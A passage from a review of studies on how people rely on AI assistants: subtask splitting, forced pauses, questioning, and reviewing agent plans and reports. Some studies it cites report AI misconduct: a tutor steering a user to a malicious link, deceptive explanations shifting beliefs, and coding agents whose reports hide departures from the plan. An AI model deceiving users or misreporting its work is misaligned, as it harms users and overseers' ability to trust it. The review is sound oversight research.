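| Understanding a long story | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Mixed reasoning puzzles | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Very hard academic questions | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Spotting a deceptive AI | 17 | 9 | 14 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 46 | 36 |

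Splitting questions into subtasks helped most with questions that required looking up facts. These often involved a chain of facts, such as the year of one event and then the politician who took office that year. People could search for each fact separately, and they handled almost half of the subtasks. Even so, the gain over people working alone was two questions out of 20.

The larger gain on long stories, from six to ten correct answers, reflects the AI's reading rather than better human judgment. The model did nearly all the work, passing only 0.5% of the subtasks to people, and got the same number right as it did alone. People therefore received too few subtasks to support Xu and colleagues' suggestion that the subtasks focused their attention on the relevant passages.

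The method failed completely at spotting deception, a task in which people had to judge whether an AI in a recorded conversation was behaving suspiciously. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link while discussing gardening. GPT-5-mini split this into ten subtasks about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away, and none about the tutor's behaviour, so people could not have caught the deception however carefully they answered. Whoever chooses the steps also chooses what the user will look at, which was also the problem, on a smaller scale, with the mistaken hint in the price example.

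Splitting the problem into subtasks failed on the science questions for a different reason. Many required people to consider several expert-level constraints together, which separate subtasks could not capture. On some, the model's confidence scores were high for every subtask, so it passed none to people, including those that needed checking, and its final answer was wrong.

The paper is inconsistent about whether people saw the model's proposed answers to the subtasks. The descriptions of the method and the interface include these answers, but the results section and the analysis of overreliance describe people answering without seeing them. It is more likely that people did see them, because the interface description specifies green badges beside confident answers and orange highlighting on uncertain ones.

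This matters because Xu and colleagues use the supposed absence of AI answers to explain why splitting questions into subtasks did not cause overreliance. They compare it with a condition in which people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with an explanation. In that condition, accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9% on questions the AI had answered correctly, but only from 19.3% to 24.6% on those it had got wrong, an increase that could be due to chance. With subtasks, accuracy did not change significantly on either kind of question. This could mean that people resisted the AI's influence or that they got little from the help. Because the AI produced the final answers in the subtask condition, those answers are also a poor measure of what people chose to rely on.

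### Guidance on how to use a chatbot

"Guidance" can also mean advice that people receive before they open the chatbot. Kumar, Musabirov and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Guidance and Interaction Strategies for LLM Use on Learner Performance*, tested four versions:

- a list of tips
- two examples of helpful conversations
- an exercise in drafting an opening question and reflecting on it
- an instruction to solve the problem first and then refine the solution with the chatbot

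The researchers first studied 145 computer science students, who worked on a database assignment with a chatbot based on GPT-3. They had instructed the chatbot never to give the solution. Because every student had this kind of chatbot, the study can't show whether withholding answers works better than giving them. Students told to solve the problem first scored somewhat lower on the assignment than the others (56.9 against 61.4 out of 100) and about the same on the exam two weeks later (56.0 against 55.0). With so few students, chance could explain both differences.

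The online experiment gave 356 people four school maths questions and a chatbot. Some used plain GPT-3, and others used a version instructed to teach through explanations, examples and open-ended guidance. People did about equally well with either chatbot, and with any kind of advice or none. The paper's abstract says direct answers marginally improved performance, but the difference between the chatbots was not statistically significant (p = .37). The teaching version was not instructed to withhold answers, so the experiment did not cleanly compare guidance with direct answers.

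Trust rose in the classroom, from a median of 4 to 5 out of 7, but fell online, from an average of 4.36 before the task to 3.49 after it. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the online chatbot may have given people wrong or unhelpful responses. Neither study recorded how often people accepted a wrong response, so the lower trust could reflect better judgment or just disappointment.

### When people follow correct guidance and still get it wrong

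When an assistant leaves the conclusion to the user, the user may get it wrong. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (Zheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) found many apparent cases of this in 315 conversations between students and GPT-4, recorded during university quizzes in autumn 2023. The chatbot could give complete answers, but students often asked for only part of what they needed, such as a formula, and did the rest themselves.

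In 66 conversations (20.9%), the student followed correct and relevant help from the chatbot but still got the final answer wrong. In 65 others, the student followed such help and got the right answer, so following good guidance led to a correct answer only about half the time.

In one pair of conversations, two students asked a chatbot for the formula relating heat to entropy, and it correctly told both that the change in entropy is the heat divided by the temperature. One student divided 100 by 20 and got the question wrong, while the other divided 100 by 293 and got it right. The formula requires the temperature in kelvins, and 20 degrees Celsius is about 293 kelvins. The first student seems not to have known to make this conversion, which a full worked answer would have included.

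The 20.9% figure is approximate because GPT-4o labelled whether the chatbot's help was correct and relevant and whether the student had followed it. The researchers checked its labels against a small set of conversations that people had labelled, and the two agreed more than 85% of the time. The line between following advice and ignoring it is also unclear. The paper classes the first entropy conversation as one in which the student followed the advice, but its explanation of the example says the student did not.

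The results in the other categories give more reason for caution. When students followed wrong advice, 17 of their 30 final answers were correct, a slightly higher share than when they followed correct and relevant advice. Some of the labels may be wrong, or the quiz answers may have depended on many things besides the chatbot's help. Students also chose when to ask for help and when to follow it, so Zheng and colleagues could not measure how much the help changed the students' results.

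When the assistant withholds its answer, failures like the entropy answer can also look like rejected advice. If such failures explain some of the underreliance in the jar task, clearer or more complete steps would address that part, but people who don't trust the advice would need a reason to use it.

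## Do questions and forced pauses reduce overreliance?

An assistant can also state its answer but use cognitive forcing, such as a delay, to make the user think before accepting it. Or it can turn its reasoning into questions.

Cognitive forcing comes from medicine, where many diagnostic errors result from bias or from combining the facts badly rather than from a lack of knowledge. Medical schools can teach doctors about these biases, but a forcing function is used while a doctor is making a decision. It may require the doctor to complete a checklist, take a "diagnostic time-out" before settling on a diagnosis, or explicitly rule out an alternative.

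In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the technique to AI advice. They suspected that people rarely weigh each explanation on its merits and instead form a general view of whether the AI is competent. A pause might interrupt that habit. It also lets people think the advice over without losing time, since they have to wait 30 seconds anyway.

### Three ways to make people pause

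Participants saw pictures of meals. They had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour, choosing both from lists of about ten. A simulated AI was right on 75% of the meals. On the others, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised, so participants could notice if one, such as rice, was missing from the list.

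The analysis covered 199 online workers, who each used two interfaces for 12 scored meals apiece. Some interfaces showed the suggestion and explanation immediately. Three others used cognitive forcing:

- Answering first: participants made their own choice, then saw the suggestion and could change their minds.
- Waiting: the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds, during which the screen showed a message that the AI was processing the image.
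- Asking: the suggestion stayed hidden unless participants clicked a button to see it.

The table combines the three forcing designs, which did not differ significantly from one another.

| | No AI | Immediate explanation | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient removed, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient removed, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's wrong suggestion followed | – | 64% | 48% |
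| Right ingredient removed and best replacement chosen, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Right ingredient removed and best replacement chosen, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing reduced how often people followed it from 64% to 48%, and they found the right ingredient more than three times as often. They still did much worse than people with no AI. Over all the meals, forcing made no significant difference to accuracy, which suggests that it had a cost when the AI was right. The other figures imply how large that cost was:

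- Accuracy when the AI is right = (overall accuracy − 0.25 × accuracy when it is wrong) / 0.75

When the AI was right, by this estimate, people removed the right ingredient about 72% of the time with immediate explanations and 67% with forcing. The five-point drop is rough and could be due to chance. It is also much smaller than the 19-point gain on meals where the AI was wrong, so forcing seems to have done more than make people less willing to follow the AI. But whether forcing is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong. If it had been wrong on one meal in ten and people had reacted in the same way, forcing would have lowered overall accuracy by two or three points.

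Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. Their main evidence is a correlation between liking and trusting an interface more and doing worse with it when the AI was wrong. That could mean only that people who trust an AI follow it more. On average, participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than immediate explanations (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5). They also rated the forcing designs slightly lower on trust (3.72 against 3.91) and on wanting to use them often (3.62 against 3.78), but neither of these two differences was significant.

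### Who benefits from forcing

Cognitive forcing requires mental effort, so it might be most helpful to people who enjoy that effort. Buçinca and colleagues measured this trait, called need for cognition, with a four-item questionnaire and split participants at the median. The table shows how each half did when the AI was wrong.

| | High need for cognition: explanation | High: forcing | Low need for cognition: explanation | Low: forcing |
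|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient removed | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Right ingredient removed and best replacement chosen | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |
| AI's wrong suggestion followed | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |

The researchers conclude that forcing mostly benefited people high in need for cognition, and warn that it could widen the gap between them and others. The evidence for this is fairly weak. Both groups improved by a similar amount at removing the right ingredient. On the full task, the high group gained nine points and the other group gained three, and only the high group's gain was statistically significant. But that does not establish that the groups differ, because the researchers analysed them separately and did not test the difference.

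People high in need for cognition also liked forcing less. Their average trust fell from 3.89 to 3.56, while trust among people low in need for cognition stayed at 3.93. If users could turn the feature off, some of the people it helped most might therefore do so.

Need for cognition also mattered without forcing in the experiments by Jones and colleagues and by Shaw and Nave, so readers could easily mistake its general advantage for a special benefit from forcing.

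### Later tests of forcing

Forcing has failed on at least one more serious task, judging the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations. The failure was most marked among people low in need for cognition. Forcing may have failed because a prediction about someone's future behaviour is harder to check than a list of ingredients that is missing rice.

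*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested whether leaving gaps in an explanation would make people engage with it. In one experiment, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network. In another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Everyone saw a suggested solution with no explanation, a partial one or a full one. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with none, but full explanations reduced it more. The gaps may have made people think, but they also left people with less information for checking the suggestion. As in the maze experiments, how easily people could see errors seems to have mattered more than how much work they had to do.

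Forced pauses may be more useful when they appear only at certain moments. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested interfaces that changed with the user's level of trust. When trust was high, a forced pause reduced inappropriate reliance and improved the accuracy of final decisions. When trust was low, a ten-second message that the AI was "thinking" did not reduce underreliance. A delay can slow down someone who would accept an answer too quickly, but it doesn't give a sceptical user a reason to believe the answer.

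A drawback of answering first is that people may defend their answer, as the veterinary radiologists seem to have done. Most of this research involves one suggestion at a time, although *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) extends cognitive forcing to multi-step plans in AI-assisted writing.

### Explanations turned into questions

A pause only gives people time to think, whereas a question can direct their attention to a particular point. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) had 204 people judge whether statements about divisive social issues were logically valid. Some got no feedback, some got an AI's explanation, and others got the relevant information phrased as a question. People who got questions recognised flawed arguments significantly more often than either other group. They also had a stronger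 desire to check other sources before making up their minds, according to MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*.

However, the experiment could not measure overreliance because the AI never gave participants wrong feedback to reject. The gain was in spotting invalid arguments, which participants could also have achieved by becoming more suspicious of every argument.

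The questions could also give away much of the answer. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a page of design advice, reproduces one about an argument that government action can't achieve equality of opportunity because a British equality bill from 2010 was eventually repealed. The AI's question was whether the failure of one bill means that other government actions must fail too. The answer is plainly no, so the user only has to agree and doesn't need to find the flaw, which is generalising from a single case.

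A mistaken assistant could use the same form to mislead people. Someone might validly argue that every shop on a street closes on Sundays, the bakery is on that street, and so the bakery closes on Sundays. But an assistant that misread "every shop" as "the other shops" might ask, "If the other shops close on Sundays, does it follow that the bakery does?" Again the natural answer is no, and a user who gives it will reject a valid argument while feeling that they found the flaw themselves.

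A question reveals less about the assistant's conclusion if the assistant would ask it regardless of what it had concluded. "What would have to be true for this conclusion to follow?" is one example. But such a question is less helpful to a user who doesn't know how to answer it. Microsoft recommends pointed questions instead, but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and advises testing them with a system's actual users.

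Questions for experts can have the same problem. In *Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions*, Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2026) added five questions to a system that predicts how well treatments for chronic low back pain will work. One asked clinicians how confident they were in their decision, but the text beside it named surgery as the most effective treatment, with a predicted effectiveness of 59.92%. Another, written by a language model, assumed that the clinician would prioritise conservative care despite several concerns about the patient, and asked why. A few of the model's questions mentioned facts that were not in the patient data, such as haemoglobin levels.

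Fischer and colleagues interviewed six spine specialists who saw the prototype. The specialists thought the five questions would do little for their own reflection. Some questions covered things they always consider, such as previous surgery, and others covered things they thought less important, such as the patient's age. They thought the questions would be more useful as reminders at the end of a long day, or as a way for novices to learn how the system works. The researchers did not test whether the questions changed any decisions.

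*Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs* (2025) reports an experiment in which 589 people judged news headlines. Deceptive AI explanations increased belief in false headlines and reduced belief in true ones more than a wrong label alone did. The experiment used explanations, so it is unclear whether the same content would mislead people as much if phrased as questions.

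### A chatbot that questions a writer's arguments

*Critical Inker* (Hugenroth, Danry and Maes, 2026) describes a writing tool that uses questions to expose weak reasoning. The user first writes an essay without feedback. A language model then identifies the claims and the reasons given for them, and judges whether each reason supports its claim. In one version of the tool, the user sees the flaws marked in the text with explanations. In the other, a chatbot instructed not to reveal the flaws asks about them one at a time, for example how a particular reason supports the claim. Once the user states the problem, the chatbot adds a comment to the essay as a reminder to fix it.

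The model judged validity correctly on 87 of 100 test items. If it did as well on real essays, it would misjudge about one link in eight, sometimes missing a flaw and sometimes reporting one in a sound argument. Essays may be harder, because the test items were pairs of short sentences.

Users can infer the chatbot's verdict even though it doesn't state it, because it asks only about arguments the model has flagged as faulty, and a progress bar shows how many issues remain. A writer whose argument was sound therefore has some incentive to find fault with it. Conversation also tends to persuade people more than a bare answer does, which could add to the pressure.

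Seven people tried the tool, four of them with the chatbot. One said it "let me think for myself instead of just writing it for me". Another complained that it asked a question the next sentences of the essay already answered, but found that arguing with it helped develop the point. The researchers did not measure whether people accepted wrong criticism or whether their essays improved, so the pilot provides no evidence about overreliance.

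### Questions for mechanical designers

In *Exploring the Potential of Metacognitive Support Agents for Human-AI Co-Creation*, Gmeiner, Luo and colleagues (2025) observed how questions affect people's work on a longer task. Twenty people trained in mechanical engineering designed a bracket to hold a ship's engine, using software that generates designs from the user's specifications. They had to specify the forces on the bracket, where it would be attached, and the space to leave clear for bolts. Mistakes would produce a bracket that was too weak or impossible to install.

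Five people received each form of support. One voice agent only asked questions. Another prompted participants to plan and sketch, and made suggestions. A third passed on any help an expert from the software company chose to give, except telling participants what to do. All three agents were people typing messages for a synthetic voice to read out. The researchers gave each bracket one point for each of five requirements it met, such as strength and room for the bolts.

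| Support | Scores out of 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Questions only | 2, 5, 3, 5, 5 | 4.0 |
| Planning, sketching and suggestions | 2, 3, 4, 5, 2 | 3.2 |
| Expert's own approach | 5, 3, 1, 4, 4 | 3.4 |
| None | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 |

Fourteen of the 15 people with support did better than everyone without it, so help clearly made a difference. With only five people in each group, the differences between the three kinds of support could easily be due to chance. The person asking the questions knew the task, could see the designer's screen, and had instructions to watch for settings that conflicted with the brief. A real AI system might miss those conflicts or detect some that weren't there.

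Several of the agent's questions exposed errors. One designer had generated weak brackets and didn't know why. The agent asked why the software might have produced those shapes, and the designer realised that the forces were on the wrong side. Another designer thought about how someone would service the bracket and added room for tools around the bolts. About a quarter of the agent's 118 questions led designers to consider something new.

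Questions also did harm. One designer had corrected a faulty set of forces with the agent's help. When the agent later asked what would happen if the forces were wrong, the designer began to doubt the corrected forces and changed them for the worse. Someone who thinks an assistant can see their mistakes may well take such a question as a warning, even though the agent hadn't said anything was wrong.

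Another designer had applied a force to a part of the bracket that was also fixed in place, which cancels the force in the simulation. When the agent asked why, the designer gave a mistaken explanation and became more committed to it. This designer received 38 questions, the most in the group, and considered something new after eight of them, but ended with a score of 2. Direct advice can also fail. Two designers with the suggesting agent did not fix faulty forces even after it pointed them out and proposed corrections.

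The study was mostly about designers' own mistakes. The software followed their specifications, so they overrelied on it only if they accepted unsuitable brackets it produced. The two failures are individual cases, so they don't show how often questions cause such errors.

### Thinking or steering

Questions can improve decisions by making people think, or by steering them towards the assistant's view. Thinking should help people even when the assistant is wrong, whereas steering should help when it is right and hurt when it is wrong. Suppose steering raises accuracy by ten points when the assistant is right and lowers it by ten when the assistant is wrong. If the assistant is always right, accuracy rises by ten points, which could be mistaken for the effect of critical thinking. If it is right half the time, average accuracy doesn't change.

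Danry and colleagues can't separate the two effects because their AI never erred. The meal experiment can separate them better, because a 30-second wait contains no hint about the answer, and people did better with the forcing designs when the AI was wrong. But hiding the suggestion behind a button could reduce overreliance just because some people never looked at it, and the main results combine all three designs. The design sessions show both effects in individual people but don't measure the size of either.

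People can change their political views without reasoning better. In *Beyond argumentation*, Socratic dialogue with an AI led people to moderate their political positions. Transcripts suggested that they considered other perspectives more but that their arguments did not improve. The effect was concentrated in certain groups, including people who had been less confident at the start. Participants' sense of agency was the same across conditions, so people may not notice when a conversation has steered them.

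An experiment could separate the effects of questions and pauses by giving four groups an assistant that is sometimes wrong. One group would get direct answers, one would be asked pointed questions, one would be asked the same general question each time, and one would wait for an equal time. If the last three groups all catch more of the assistant's errors than the direct-answer group, time to think is probably enough. If pointed questions help only when the assistant is right, people are following its lead.

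## Does working through a task with the assistant help people check software, data and agent work?

Most of the experiments so far involved a single answer to a single question. Assistants also produce spreadsheets, data analyses and chains of actions such as booking a trip. These are harder to check because an early mistake can carry through to later steps. Suppose an assistant adds up a year of sales by month but reads "3/4" as 3 April when the file means 4 March. The monthly totals will be wrong even if the arithmetic is correct, and a chart of them will look normal.

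Users can check the plan before the work starts, each step as it happens, or the result at the end. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers do all three when they use software agents (AI systems that carry out a series of actions on their own), and also set limits on the agent beforehand. These checks can catch different mistakes. As *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out, someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of an action. In the sales example, the plan to "group sales by month" is fine, and the mistake appears only when the assistant reads the dates.

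### Guided and automated help with software

For *Do It For Me vs. Do It With Me* (2025), Khurana, Su and colleagues built two assistants for Google Sheets and the design program Figma. One tried to carry out the user's whole request automatically. The other gave step-by-step instructions with pictures of the relevant buttons, and offered to automate simple steps such as sorting a column. Twenty people used both assistants on tasks such as charting the regional sales of the top five products or designing a web page with a login section. None of them had used Figma before.

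| | Sheets: automated | Sheets: guided | Figma: automated | Figma: guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who finished the task | 0 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Average share of the task completed | 35% | 88.5% | 20% | 55% |
| Accuracy on the completed part | 12% | 82% | 5% | 40% |

Most participants felt more in control with the guided assistant (18 of 20 in Sheets and 16 of 20 in Figma), and 16 said it helped them learn the steps. Six preferred the automated assistant, mostly men who worked in computer science and wanted to save time. One participant over 55 also preferred it because they had little patience for experimenting with the software.

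The automated assistant was a weak comparison. It tried to match each request to one ready-made function, so it tended to fail on requests with several parts, and the researchers had chosen tasks that needed several stages of help. The scoring also compared participants' work with an ideal sequence of steps, which favours an assistant that lists steps. The experiment therefore shows that guidance can beat unreliable automation, but not how guidance compares with an agent that usually gets the whole task right.

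Khurana and colleagues counted 192 trial-and-error attempts with the automated assistant and 89 with the guided one. About three quarters of the attempts with the automated assistant involved undoing something it had done wrong, so people clearly noticed many of its mistakes. But some of those mistakes were obvious, such as colouring a whole spreadsheet when the user wanted only the values above 40 in one column. The researchers did not plant subtle errors, or measure how often participants detected errors or how many wrong results they accepted.

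### Editable steps in data analysis and reasoning

Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, came closer to measuring this. They compared three assistants based on GPT-4 Turbo. An ordinary chatbot solved the whole problem at once and took follow-up requests. A "stepwise" assistant worked on one small goal at a time, showing its assumptions and code for each. A "phasewise" assistant first showed its assumptions about the whole task, then a plan, then the code. Users could edit the assumptions and code only in the stepwise and phasewise assistants.

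Eighteen people who regularly analysed data in Python each completed two tasks with each of the three assistants. The researchers picked tasks that all three assistants got wrong in all ten test runs. For example, when asked for the top-rated Nivea products, the AI overlooked some of Nivea's sub-brands and didn't clean up the column of ratings. Participants knew they had to find such mistakes, and told the experimenter when they thought the result was correct.

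They were wrong about this in 31 of 108 tasks: 13 of 36 with the chatbot, 10 of 36 with the phasewise assistant and 8 of 36 with the stepwise one. There were fewer errors with smaller steps, but the difference was far from statistically significant (p = .61). Reliably detecting a drop from 13 in 36 to 8 in 36 would take roughly 160 tasks per assistant. Completion times did not differ significantly either.

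Participants nonetheless felt more in control with both step-based assistants and found their results easier to verify. One said that being able to edit the assumptions made them more critical, whereas with the chatbot they would "just go with it". Another felt less need to check the final result after inspecting every step. Skipping that check could save effort, but it is risky if steps that look fine individually don't fit together.

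*Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to reasoning traces. Its prototype, Hippo, turns a model's long trace into a tree of topics. Users can add, edit or delete branches before the model writes its answer, and can then point to a sentence in the answer to see which branches it came from. An early version stopped at every branch for approval, which took too much of users' attention. The final version stops only when the model needs information about the user's situation.

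In a 16-person study, participants reported feeling more in control, more aware of the model's assumptions and more confident in their final decisions with Hippo than with a simpler editable display. But Hippo is designed for decisions that involve personal trade-offs and often have no single right answer, so it's unclear whether the extra confidence was justified.

### Editing a plan and approving each action

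With an agent, people can also intervene before or during the work. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested both kinds of intervention with 248 people. An agent based on GPT-3.5 planned six everyday tasks and carried them out in a simulation. One group could edit the plan, another could approve or correct each action, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither. Three of the six initial plans had flaws. The table shows how often each group got the right result.

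| Task | Initial plan | No involvement | Actions only | Plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| TV repair booking | Flawed | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Alarms | Correct | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Flights | Correct | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | Correct | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
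| Average | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Checking each action helped most with the trip to Japan, for which the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. But more than three quarters of the people who could correct its actions still ended up with the wrong trip. Editing the plan helped with the currency exchange, where the plan put two transactions in one step, although the agent could perform only one action per step. That flaw broke a formatting rule that participants had just learned in a tutorial, so people who missed it might still notice a flaw in a plan's logic.

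Editing also made good plans worse. Experts would have given the original alarm plan 5 out of 5, but the edited versions averaged 4.3 in one group and 4.8 in the other, and the agent set the alarms correctly less often. Of 717 tasks that began with a high-quality plan, 235 still ended with a wrong result because of mistakes in carrying out the plan.

Participants widely trusted plausible but flawed plans. Among those who couldn't edit the plan, 80% to 89% trusted the currency plan, which never worked, and 90% to 97% trusted the TV repair plan, which worked less than half the time. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement".

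However, He and colleagues counted trust in any imperfect plan as a mistake, which is too strict. In the group with no involvement, 79% of people trusted the flawed plan for the credit card payment, and that plan produced the right result 78% of the time. Their trust was reasonable if they were judging whether the task would succeed, as the researchers had asked them to.

People who could edit plans were less confident in them, and people who approved actions were less confident in how the agent carried out the task. But neither group became better at judging when to trust the agent. Involvement also made the work more demanding without consistently improving the results.

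### Asking people to examine a plan

People might review plans better if the software made them think about specific weaknesses. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of doing this, both forms of cognitive forcing, with 214 people who reviewed GPT-4o's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, that carried over into the draft.

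In the "assumptions" group, participants chose a step and said what the AI must have assumed, picking from a list or writing their own answer. In the "what if" group, they chose the most important step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth did neither. All participants then wrote feedback, and the researchers used it to judge whether each participant had accepted a flawed output.

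Overreliance was lowest in the assumptions group and highest in the "what if" group. The difference was statistically significant but small (Cramér's V = 0.19, on a scale from 0 to 1), which for groups of this size means a gap of at most about 19 percentage points. Neither group differed significantly from the one with no exercise, so this comparison doesn't establish that either exercise reduces overreliance. The assumptions group also rejected sound outputs least often, though not significantly so, and there is therefore no sign that the exercise simply made people suspicious.

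A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, found the opposite, with the odds of accurate feedback in the assumptions group 0.45 times those in the group with no exercise. It also reversed another unadjusted result, finding higher rather than lower accuracy on tasks with errors. Both reversals would make sense if the model was predicting inaccurate feedback, in which case the assumptions exercise did work better than no exercise. The paper doesn't resolve the contradiction, so the result only weakly supports either conclusion.

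If the assumptions exercise in Ghosh and colleagues' study helps people review plans, it may be because it shows them what a plan takes for granted, rather than because of the kind of thinking it encourages. GPT-4o wrote the exercise's options, so participants saw possible assumptions spelled out for each step they examined. The "what if" questions came from a fixed template and added no such information. In separate interviews, one participant who didn't know how to start checking a draft realised through the assumptions exercise that the AI had relied on information it didn't have.

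### Reviewing what an agent has done

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent that uses a web browser, with 12 participants in each. In the first, participants could edit the agent's plan, watch it work, take over the browser and read a record of its steps. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and guessed it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them found the correct answer.

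The record was long and repetitive, so the researchers tried three kinds of summary in the second study. Participants identified wrong answers as wrong 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. These figures are only suggestive because each summary came with different questions, and the agent had got only two of them wrong. People who accepted wrong answers often explained that the process looked reasonable, but an agent can visit sensible websites in a sensible order and still misread one of them.

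For the third study, the researchers built a new display around requirements and assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it than with the original record. Their overall accuracy was about the same, though twelve people are too few to rule out a modest gain. When they missed an error using the new display, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right.

### When agents do a day's work

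Reviewing every step soon becomes impractical as tasks get longer. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, analysed 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents for their own projects. The agents took 355,942 actions, an average of about 65 per session with any recorded actions. At 30 seconds per action, reviewing 65 would take about half an hour. If a day's work took 1,000 actions, reviewing them would take more than eight hours, which could be as long as doing the work without an agent.

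Reading the agent's final report is much faster, but the reports referred to only about one action in 11. Many of the missing actions may have been trivial, such as opening a file. The method also matched each statement to at most one action, so a report that the agent had "updated all ten files" would count as covering only one action. More seriously, reports resembled the original plan more closely when the agent had departed further from it. A developer who approves the plan and then reads only the report could easily miss the change.

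Many people don't review an agent's work in detail. In a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 30.8% of software practitioners said they review an agent's changes step by step. Several interviewees skipped or gave up on the agent's displayed reasoning because there was too much of it. Asking users for approval doesn't ensure a careful review. *Waypoint* (2026) cites a system whose users approved 82% of its coding plans, which could mean that the plans were good or that people barely read them. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Anthropic and Perplexity have identified approval fatigue, in which users get used to the requests and stop examining them, as a weakness of their agents' safeguards.

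One way to reduce the load is to ask for approval only before actions that are hard to undo. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's data, 1,148 actions (0.3%) matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and everything in it. Developers would have had to approve about one action in every 310, or one every five sessions. But these approvals wouldn't catch the misread dates in the sales example, since reading a file is harmless in itself.

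Software could also look for the choices that most need a person's attention. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a test of whether automated monitors can find important choices that an agent made without telling the user, such as filling a gap in the instructions with its own assumption. The monitor must also locate the evidence for the user to check. A monitor that flagged "dates read as day/month" would let the user find the sales error quickly. If the monitor missed that choice, a user who checked only flagged choices would have no reason to look at the dates.

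## Do people who were guided do better once the assistant is gone?

Someone who can't do a task can rarely check an assistant's work on it. The student who put 20 degrees Celsius into the entropy formula would probably have accepted the same mistake from a chatbot. If guidance teaches people to do the work themselves, it could help them catch errors later and keep working when no assistant is available. But better unaided performance doesn't guarantee less overreliance, because even a skilled person may accept a wrong answer when checking it takes too much effort.

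### Better skills, same overreliance

*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, discussed earlier, measured both outcomes. Its 628 online participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people, such as a retired 62-year-old woman who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. They answered five questions alone, then 14 with an AI that was right on ten of them, then five more alone.

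Everyone who had the AI saw its choice with either an ordinary or a contrastive explanation. For the retired woman, the contrastive explanation was that many people would pick resistance training, but pilates does more for flexibility.

| Help on the 14 questions | Correct afterwards, alone | AI's wrong suggestions followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | – |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with the choice people were likely to make | 47% | 58% |
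| Contrast with a random choice | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the participant's own first choice | 43% | 59% |

Participants who saw the AI's choice contrasted with the one a person would likely make did significantly better once the AI was gone than those who saw ordinary explanations, but both groups followed 58% of the AI's wrong suggestions. Gajos and Mamykina had found a lasting benefit only when the assistant withheld its recommendation, but in this study people learned from an assistant that gave one. Participants who had to choose first did not learn detectably more than those who saw ordinary explanations.

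The 58% figure exaggerates the AI's influence, because the AI's wrong suggestions were the answers untrained people were most likely to choose anyway. The researchers also measured overreliance while participants were still learning. They did not bring the AI back after the final test, when participants who had learned more might have caught more of its mistakes.

### Two AI tutors in a Turkish high school

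*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) compared an ordinary chatbot with a hint-giving tutor in a trial with nearly 1,000 students. About fifty maths classes at one high school took part in four 90-minute sessions covering about 15% of the semester's curriculum.

In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, students worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems, and both scores counted towards students' grades. The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of help during practice:

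- Books and notes: students had no AI.
- GPT Base: students used a chatbot based on GPT-4 that worked much like ChatGPT.
- GPT Tutor: students used the same model, with instructions to ask for their work so far, give hints in small steps and never reveal the full solution.

The table shows scores out of 100. The scores for the two AI groups combine the average for books and notes with the estimated effect of the AI.

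| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

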